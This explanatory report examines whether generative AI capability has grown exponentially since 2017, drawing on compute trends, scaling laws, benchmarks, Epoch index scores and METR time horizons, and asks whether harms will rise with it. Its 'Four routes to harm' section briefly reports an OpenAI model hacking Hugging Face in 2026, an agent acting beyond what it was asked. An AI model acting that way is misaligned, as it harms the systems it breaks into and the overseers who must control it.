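# Exponential growth in generative AI since 2017 and whether its harms will keep growing with it

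## What the claim says and how to test it

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound, video or code after learning patterns from large amounts of data. Their modern history begins in 2017, when the Google Brain paper *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, a design for neural networks. Most earlier language networks worked through a text word by word, keeping a running summary. A transformer weighs the words of a passage against one another in a single step, so engineers can spread its training over many chips and train far larger models on far more text. OpenAI used the design for GPT-1 in 2018, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Image generators such as DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion followed in 2021 and 2022. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and it had more than 100 million users within two months.

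OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In September 2024 it released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering. GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Franzen reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) that OpenAI thinks GPT-6 Astra likely marks the onset of artificial general intelligence, which the company defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, and Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called it the company's strongest model. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google released Gemini 4 Neon.

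A common claim combines three statements: that capability (what a system can do when tested) has grown exponentially since 2017, that this growth has caused harms, and that the harms will keep growing along with capability. Someone could accept any one of these and doubt the next.

Each part of the claim needs different evidence. Testing whether capability has grown exponentially requires a measure without a ceiling, tracked over enough years to show whether it keeps doubling at the same pace. A percentage score is useful only for a while, because it stops at 100. Testing whether the growth caused harm requires cases of harm and some idea of what would have happened without the newer models, since people forged pictures and invented quotations long before 2017. The forecast that harm will keep growing requires all of this evidence, plus a reason to expect the link between capability and harm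 to continue.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make an academic version of the claim in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They describe AI as "advancing exponentially" and argue that developing it within a growth-oriented economy is likely to increase social, environmental and existential risks. They attribute much of the danger to the economic system and propose remedies such as caps on resource use, so even this fairly alarmed version does not imply that more capability produces more harm by itself.

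### Exponential growth and S-curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If x₀ is its starting value and d its doubling time, its value at time t is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d)

A quantity that starts at x₀ and grows exponentially reaches 2x₀ after one doubling time and 1,024x₀ after ten. Growth is exponential if the doubling time stays constant, even if it is thirty years. A quantity that adds the same large amount each year grows linearly, although people often use "exponential" in everyday speech to mean just "fast".

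Small differences in the doubling time, d, greatly change long projections. O'Neill and colleagues take a doubling time of about seven months and extrapolate to AI that is roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. That factor amounts to a little over twelve doublings, or some 86 months. With a doubling time of six months, the same 86 months would give a factor of about 20,000. O'Neill and colleagues measure capability by the length of task that a model completes with 80% reliability, which is only one possible measure, and they add that it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

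In exponential growth, a quantity grows at a rate proportional to its size. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) starts from this equation, dx/dt = kx in the present notation, and generalises it to dx/dt = kxʳ. Growth is slower than exponential when r is below 1 and faster when r is above 1. In the faster case, the equation reaches infinity at a finite date, though Ord expects something to stop any real process before then. Only r = 1 gives an exponential, which is why economists call exponential growth a knife-edge solution. A doubling time that keeps shrinking is therefore evidence against strictly exponential growth, but it isn't reassuring, because it means that growth is faster than exponential.

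Real growth also runs into limits. Ord's example is logistic growth, the standard S-curve, where a braking term enters the equation:

dx/dt = kx − kx²/K

K is the ceiling. When x is 1% of K, the ceiling slows growth by only 1%, which is too little to notice. At half of K, the curve reaches its inflection point, after which each period adds less than the one before. The table compares an exponential with an S-curve that has a ceiling of 1,000. Both start at 1 with the same initial growth rate.

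| Time, in doubling times of the exponential | Exponential | S-curve | Shortfall of the S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 6% |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 20% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 80% |

After six doublings the two curves differ by 6%, which a measurement error of 10% either way would hide. Four doublings later the exponential is twice as high as the other curve. Raising the ceiling tenfold would delay this divergence by a bit more than three doublings and leave the early rows almost unchanged, so those rows contain almost no information about where the ceiling is.

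*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) shows this problem in real data. It uses the task lengths that METR, an evaluation organisation, estimated for fifteen leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). METR had fitted an exponential to these estimates, and it fitted very well. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the same points and got a mean squared error of about 27, against 340 for METR's curve. The S-curve's inflection point was in June 2025, so it had already passed.

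That comparison is weaker than it looks. METR fitted the logarithms of the task lengths, so a 10% miss counts the same for an early model as for a late one. Ge and colleagues scored both curves in raw units, so the last few models outweigh all the others. Their S-curve also has three adjustable parameters, while the exponential has two. They acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable and that data alone cannot rule out either shape.

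Perhaps more usefully, they suggest that the exponential may consist of several S-curves. They treat a model's capability as the product of two components, the base model and the reasoning training that developers added from 2024, each with its own S-curve. When one component flattens, the next is in its steep part, and the product keeps climbing until the last component levels off. If that is right, exponential growth will continue only if new techniques keep arriving before the existing ones level off.

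### What "power" can mean

People who call generative AI more powerful may be referring to any of three quantities. Frontier capability is what the best models can do at a given time. The price of a given capability is what it costs to do a fixed task, whichever model does it. The amount of use is how often people use these systems. Price and use can matter more for harm than frontier capability does. For example, a scammer who can't afford today's best model can gain a good deal when last year's best becomes cheap.

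Prices can fall quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra and scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). These figures come from OpenAI and cover only one benchmark, so they do not establish a general rate. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also says the new models do demanding work with fewer output tokens, the word fragments by which companies bill, so a job can become cheaper even if the price per token stays the same. A day later, Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) advertised frontier-level coding and analysis at a lower cost. O'Neill and colleagues estimate that the size of the smallest model that can solve a given hard problem halves every three months.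 Smaller models cost less to run and fit on more people's machines.

How fast use is growing depends heavily on what one counts. According to OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, a December 2026 study of business customers, weekly requests per active user to its large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November, while all requests per active user rose 1.4-fold. If both trends were exponential, the doubling times would be about four months and about fifteen months. Neither figure reflects growth in the number of users or covers people who use ChatGPT at home.

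The same study makes a rare direct comparison of capability with use. OpenAI's economists sorted the tasks in the GDPval benchmark by the company department that would do them, then checked whether departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more over GPT-5.5 also shifted more of their requests to frontier models. Across 19 departments the correlation was 0.34, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in usage growth. With so few data points, a correlation of this size could easily be chance. Better models may well draw more use, but this evidence is too weak to predict growth in use from growth in capability.

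### Uses, harm rate and severity

Yearly harm is the product of three numbers:

H = N × p × s

N is the number of uses in the year. The harm rate p is the share of those uses that end in harm despite safeguards. A safeguard is anything that makes harm rarer or milder, including refusals trained into a model, filters, monitoring, restricted access and laws. The average severity of a harmful use is s, measured in whatever unit suits the case, such as dollars or victims. N × p is the number of harmful uses, so the equation is true by definition and no evidence could refute it. It is useful because anyone who predicts more harm must then say which of the three numbers will rise, and by how much.

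In an invented example, people use a system a billion times in a year, two uses in a million end in harm, and the average loss is $500. That makes 2,000 harmful uses and a total loss of $1 million. The next year, use triples to three billion, while better safeguards halve the harm rate to one in a million. If the average loss stays the same, there are now 3,000 harmful uses and a total loss of $1.5 million, so total harm has grown by 50% even though each use is half as likely to cause harm.

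Harm falls despite growing use when p × s shrinks by a larger factor than N rises. If uses triple, p × s has to drop below a third of its old level. Exponential growth makes this condition hard to keep meeting, because if uses double every d months, p × s must repeatedly halve in less than d months. If a filter halves the harm rate once and never improves, total harm returns to its old level after exactly one doubling time and keeps rising as before.

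Capability is not a term in the equation, but it can affect every term. More capable systems attract more use. They may make fewer mistakes, which lowers p, or give a criminal better help, which raises it, and they can do more damage when something goes wrong. Developers can also change p without changing capability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. These differences affect who can get the model to do dangerous things, but not what it is able to do.

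The equation still holds for rare and very large harms, but past data give poor estimates of p and s. If one use in a hundred billion led to a catastrophe, that single event would dominate the total harm, but data from years without such an event would not reflect it.

### Four routes to harm

The three factors behave differently depending on how the harm comes about. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the system to do something harmful, such as make a sexual image of a real woman or break into a computer. By default, better models make more of these attempts succeed, and falling prices lead more people to try. Safeguards have to work against people who are trying to get around them.

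Errors, such as court decisions that a chatbot makes up and a lawyer then cites in a brief, are nearly the reverse because nobody wants them. Developers and users both gain from a lower error rate, so p should fall as models improve. Total harm can still grow if use grows faster than p falls, or if people stop checking for errors because they seldom see one.

Agents, models that use tools and carry out a task over many steps with little human input, can also take actions that nobody asked for. In 2026 one of OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company decided in August to slow its frontier development, as Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* recounts. An agent with more skill and more access can do more before anyone stops it, so on this route capability bears most directly on severity. (If a person orders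 the break-in, it counts as misuse, whatever the agent's part in it.)

By-product harms can occur without bad intent or malfunction. Every request uses electricity, even a useful one, so p is 1 and the total depends on the number of uses and the energy each one takes. More efficient chips and smaller models reduce this harm, but refusals and filters have little effect on it. Training a model also uses electricity, and the total must include that either as a separate item or as a share added to each use.

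## Training compute and test scores since 2017

### Training compute

Growth in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, can be traced back to the first transformer. Researchers estimate it from the number of chips, how long they ran and how many operations each carried out per second. The Google team trained the larger of its 2017 transformers on eight chips for three and a half days, and put the total at 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI lists a lower figure, about 7.4 × 10¹⁸, in its database *Data on AI Models* because it assumed that the chips ran at roughly a third of their rated speed.

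Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the most of any known training run. That is about 68 million times the transformer's figure, or 26 doublings in 97 months, one every 3.7 months. Google's own higher figure for the transformer would give a doubling time of 4.0 months.

Those 26 doublings did not come at an even pace. OpenAI reported about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 in May 2020, so more than 15 of them fell in the first three years, one every 2.3 months. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the doubling time was 5.8 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which follows the leading models rather than two hand-picked ones, gives growth of 5 times a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. Growth was faster at first because the 2017 model ran on a single machine, and a large company could easily afford a thousand times the cost. Since 2020,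 training compute has come about as close to a true exponential as anything in the field, but the faster early growth means that the whole period since 2017 does not fit one.

There are no public estimates of training compute for the closed models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, because their developers do not disclose training details. Poleg, who charts the running record from Epoch AI's database, warns that estimates for recent and undisclosed models are uncertain and may change. A model trained with more compute than Grok 4 may well exist.

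### From prediction error to skill

Training compute is an input, and what it buys most directly is better prediction. A language model learns by guessing the next token, or word fragment, in a text, over and over. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their errors. Formulas of this kind are called scaling laws:

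L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, the model's average prediction error per token. The error on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a perfect predictor would score 0. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A and B set the size of the errors that come from having too few parameters and too little text, and the exponents a and b set how quickly those errors shrink as N and D grow. DeepMind's fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

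Because the exponents are small, reducing the error takes large increases in compute. To halve A/Nᵃ, a developer needs 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many parameters (N). Halving B/Dᵇ takes about 12 times as much text (D). Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so halving both errors takes about 90 times as much compute. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text has a predicted loss of 1.94. Ninety times the compute brings that down to 1.81, and another ninetyfold increase brings it to 1.75. Even if compute grows fivefold a year, each of those steps takes nearly three years. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) refitted the DeepMind data and got different constants, which put the factor closer to 50 than 90, but compute still has to grow exponentially to keep the error falling slowly towards its floor.

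Useful skills can improve quickly even when the loss falls slowly. The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy, so a model could become far better at algebra while its average over ordinary prose hardly changed. Small differences in error rate also have large effects on long tasks. Suppose each step of a task has the same probability of failure, and one failure ruins the whole task. With a 2% failure rate per step, a model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 34 steps. At 1%, it has the same chance of finishing one of about 69. Halving the failure rate doubles the length of task a model can complete, so if failures halved at regular intervals, task length would grow exponentially. However, the loss is not a failure rate per step, and real workers (and some models) notice mistakes and go back. The arithmetic therefore only shows that skill can rise quickly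 while error falls slowly.

The formula also covers only learning from existing text, so tests are needed to find out how fast models' skills have grown. Since 2024 developers have put growing amounts of compute into reasoning training, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards right answers, and into running models for longer on each reply. Epoch AI dates an acceleration in capabilities to about the time of these changes, and notes that several came within the same few months, so their effects are hard to separate.

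### Benchmarks that run out

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how models typically soon ace a new benchmark, which is called saturation, and researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores are not comparable with the old. The result is a series of short, steep curves that cannot be joined into one. A saturated test can also overstate what models can do. According to the same article, language models beat people on a reading-comprehension benchmark by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks.

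ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles in which the player has to work out the rules, went through much of this cycle within half a year. People can solve all of it. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best leading model scored 0.5% at the release in March 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. The monthly gain rose from about 7 percentage points to about 24 between the two periods, while the score's monthly growth factor fell from about 2.8 to 1.7. The growth factor had to fall because scores cannot exceed 100%.

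On the same September day GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9%. The model was the same, but the harness was different. A harness is the software around a model that passes it the state of the test and manages what it keeps in memory. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and the higher one from a harness with memory features that OpenAI had designed. ARC Prize regards 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. Anyone who draws the trend through 99.9% credits the model with 37 points that the harness supplied. (For predicting what customers can get done, the higher score may be the better guide, since they can use good harnesses too.)

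Test questions sometimes change as well. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the set with 43 corrected problems, as part of a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new set that September. The corrections alone can't plausibly explain such a large increase, but the two scores come from different tests, so they don't give a reliable rate of improvement. Tier 4 also can't measure how much better the next model is, because scores are already close to 100%.

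### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to join the short curves into a long one. It borrows a method from school testing, where pupils who sat different exams have to be put on one scale. Each model m gets an ability Cₘ and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b, together with a slope k_b for how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The expected score is

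score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k_b(Cₘ − D_b)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. This method can compare GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra even if they share no informative test, as long as models in between took tests in common with each of them. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

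| Model | Released | ECI | Points a year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The scores come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra. The last column is rough because it uses only four models. Using all the leading models, Epoch AI finds that scores have risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Other editions of its analysis put the recent rate at about 15. The record therefore looks like two straight lines with a bend in late 2024. But a single straight line fitted best on one of the four measures of progress Epoch AI checked, which was built from a machine-learning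 test called WeirdML V2. That test allows a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. Some of the acceleration may therefore be specific to the kinds of work that developers trained for.

A straight line in index points is linear growth, but that does not by itself refute the claim of exponential growth, because the points have no natural unit. The 19% gap between GPT-4's score of 125.8 and GPT-5's 150 depends on the scale Epoch AI chose, so it does not mean that GPT-5 is 19% more capable. In the formula, equal steps in ability multiply the odds of success by equal factors. If one step takes a model from even odds to three to one, its score rises from 50% to 75%, and the next two steps take it to 90% and 96%. Measured by the odds of success on any given benchmark, linear growth in the index is exponential growth,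 though hardly anyone who speaks of exponential progress means odds.

A more useful link runs to the length of tasks. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites a rule of thumb: among the models that METR has tested, about five ECI points went with a doubling of the 80% time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes four times out of five. In symbols, if I is the index and h the horizon,

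h = h₀ · 2^((I − I₀)/5)

where h₀ is the horizon of a model that scores I₀. With the index rising 14 points a year, h doubles 2.8 times a year, or every 4.3 months. Here the growth really is exponential, but the exponent comes from the link and the link comes from a limited sample of models. If the next models needed eight points per doubling, the same straight line in the index would give a doubling time of seven months. Naam himself thinks that benchmark horizons badly overstate what models do in real research.

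### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The index has risen steadily across the industry since late 2024, but Anthropic may now be improving faster than that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

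METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its assessment. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The newsletter thezvi, which quotes the assessment at length, lists the data Anthropic shared: benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, records of gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys and spending on agents. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

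METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch index, have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 in the technical document for its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the company has not released and that outsiders can't test.

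The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only statistical error under one way of doing the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, as Bot Mutiny reports, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain that gap, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. It also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated and favour tasks whose results are easy to check, and that the company's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later rate look like an acceleration.

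If a straight line in the index represents exponential growth in capability, then a line that becomes 1.9 times as steep means that capability starts doubling 1.9 times as fast, for example every two months or so instead of every four. Growth would then be faster than exponential, at least for a while and at one company.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the present acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though other factors probably mattered a good deal when it began in late 2025. METR based the 80% estimate on interviews and internal data, and its team did not fully agree on it. Models mostly assist the researchers and don't yet make the most important contributions to training on their own. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports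 that staff who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought in informal polls and because faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, a programmer who writes code faster may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

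In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists the removed material: estimates of the acceleration in training, the division of progress between compute, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several bottlenecks. To check what caused the speed-up, an outsider would most need the division of progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a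 statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could have given others a roadmap for going faster, but he accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. Both reasons are credible, but so is the worry that a company preparing to sell shares to the public influenced which evidence was published.

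The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offered a different explanation. In Naam's summary, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, and their analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI. Naam adds that Anthropic spent part of the period catching up with the frontier, which is easier than advancing it. *Iron Makes Iron*, from an OpenAI employee's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, reports a similar objection from sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These sceptics, who work for Anthropic's competitors but were speaking for themselves, said that the company's spending on compute seems to have grown even faster than its models' capability.

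This conflicts with METR's finding less than it first appears to. METR ruled out faster growth only in *training* compute, so experiments, data or staff could have grown faster. So could the compute Anthropic uses to run its own agents, which an economist would count as a rising input and METR would count as help from AI. The two explanations overlap there, but outsiders can't tell by how much without the redacted figures. If AI assistance drives the acceleration, better models could speed up work on their successors, and growth could become self-reinforcing. If rising inputs drive it, growth will last about as long as Anthropic can keep raising its spending at this pace.

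METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months. But its view changed several times during the work, and it says it is not confident in the conclusion.

### Chips, power and money

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, well below the fivefold growth in training compute. Developers have closed part of the gap by training for longer, and Epoch AI finds that the length of leading training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. The computing capacity used for a single run has therefore had to grow about 3.6-fold a year (5 divided by 1.4). At those rates, the share of the world's AI chips that one leading run occupies doubles about every two years.

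Developers can't keep increasing training compute by making runs longer. A run of more than about nine months doesn't make economic sense, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake it. Epoch AI expects leading runs to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. After that, developers will have to increase the number of chips per run even faster or accept slower growth in training compute.

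For now, the top laboratories can still take a larger share of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI, much of that compute is held outside these laboratories, and rising revenue and funding have let Anthropic and OpenAI expand faster than the total. Within a few years, they may have little left to gain by increasing their share. Growth in compute at the top laboratories would then slow towards that of chip production, currently 2.5 times a year. It would still be exponential, but at that rate compute would double every nine months instead of every five. Chip production would have to grow faster to prevent this slowdown, and capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year.

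Power limits the size of any one site. The largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt, roughly the demand of a million American homes, and Epoch AI estimates that one that size takes about two years to build. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site overtakes it, the capacity of the largest data centre will have slightly more than doubled each year, far less than fivefold annual growth in training compute requires. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, but they then need power at each site and fast links between them.

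The cost of a leading training run rises 3.5 times a year. It rises more slowly than the compute because a dollar spent on chips buys about 49% more performance each year. At that rate, a run that costs $500 million now would cost about $75 billion in four years. Revenue has recently grown faster than this. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in early 2026. Most of the acceleration comes from Anthropic, whose revenue has been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold. Todd asks whether Anthropic can sustain that rate now that it makes up so much of the total. If combined revenue growth fell below 3.5 times a year, training would take a rising share of revenue. Epoch AI nevertheless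 expects the trends in training compute and cost to continue through 2030.

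## METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete

METR supplies the task lengths that turn the Epoch index's straight line into an exponential. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The model's own working time doesn't affect the measure, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in five minutes or take all night.

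Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no upper limit, which has made METR's chart of time horizons against model release dates unusually influential. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits the chart with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown in AI development, before that idea reached American front pages in the summer of 2026.

### How METR finds a horizon

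*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster on graphics chips takes eight hours. The longest tasks take about 30 hours.

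To get these times, METR gave most of the tasks to skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average, who knew the field but had never seen the particular problem. They spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which a single very slow worker affects less than an ordinary average. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR's researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no human times.

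Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every run as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, the pass mark is roughly what people achieved. The last step is to fit a curve to the model's results, which in Nguyen and Fithian's notation is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task and t is the task's length, in minutes for this example. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The number α measures the model's overall strength, and β measures how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The values of α and β are the ones that best match the model's successes and failures.

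Suppose a hypothetical model has α = 4.2 and β = 0.6. At p = 50%, the odds are even and their natural logarithm is 0, so log₂(t) is 4.2 / 0.6 = 7 and the 50% horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. At p = 80%, the odds are four to one and their natural logarithm is about 1.39, so log₂(t) is (4.2 − 1.39) / 0.6, or about 4.7, and the 80% horizon is about 26 minutes.

The 80% horizon is so much shorter because the chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer. This model completes 95% of four-minute tasks and still manages 24% of eight-hour ones. On such a gentle slope, moving from 50% up to 80% means going a long way back towards short tasks. In general,

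h₅₀ / h₈₀ = 2^(1.39/β)

where h₅₀ and h₈₀ are the two horizons. The ratio depends only on β, and for β = 0.6 it is about 5. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The gap can be wider. As The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports, METR put that model at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, a ratio of nearly 11. The first figure was a record, while the second was about the same as for older models. Anyone who needs reliability would care more about the second, or about a stricter one still: at 99% success, the invented model's horizon is 38 seconds. METR doesn't publish horizons that strict because it has too few tasks to measure them.

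If β stays the same, adding β to α doubles every horizon. Raising the invented model's α from 4.2 to 4.8 takes its 50% horizon from 128 minutes to 256 and its 80% horizon from 26 to 52. A steady rise in α therefore produces exponential growth in the horizon, much as a steady rise in the Epoch index does.

### Horizons and doubling times since 2019

METR has published two series, which use the same method on different sets of tasks. The original series covers models from 2019 to November 2025, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks. The table lists the two series separately.

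| Model | Released | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | about 5 hours |
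| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | | roughly 16 hours or more |

Most of the later figures come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The value for Mythos Preview is at the edge of what the tasks can measure, and METR cautions that results at that level are noisy (Faster, Please, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*).

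Part of the early improvement came from models becoming less likely to keep repeating actions that didn't work. Kwa and colleagues found this problem in 12 of 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and in 2 of 32 failed runs by o1. The most common fault in o1's runs was giving up too early, which happened in 16 of them. However, the tasks o1 failed were also harder than those GPT-4 failed.

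METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. In the 2025 paper, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate hardly affected the pace. With the larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

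Those rates lead to very different forecasts. A doubling every 207 days multiplies the horizon by 3.4 in a year, and one every 89 days multiplies it by 17. If a model has a five-hour horizon in late November 2025, the slower pace gives about 19 hours at the end of 2026 and the faster one about 115. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above the long-run trend. By March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, she already thought her software forecasts were much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

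METR's doubling time gets shorter as the starting date moves later, so the horizon hasn't grown at a single exponential rate since 2019. In the table, it doubled about every seven months between GPT-2 and GPT-4 on the original tasks. On the larger set, it doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Opus 4.6. This looks like two periods of exponential growth, with the faster one starting around the end of 2024, when reasoning models arrived and the Epoch index also began to rise faster.

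The 89-day figure is the least certain of METR's estimates because it covers the shortest period and depends heavily on the newest models, whose horizons are the hardest to measure. METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of its 33 earlier models on the larger set of tasks. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. The 196-day figure, which covers the period since 2019, therefore combines results from both sets.

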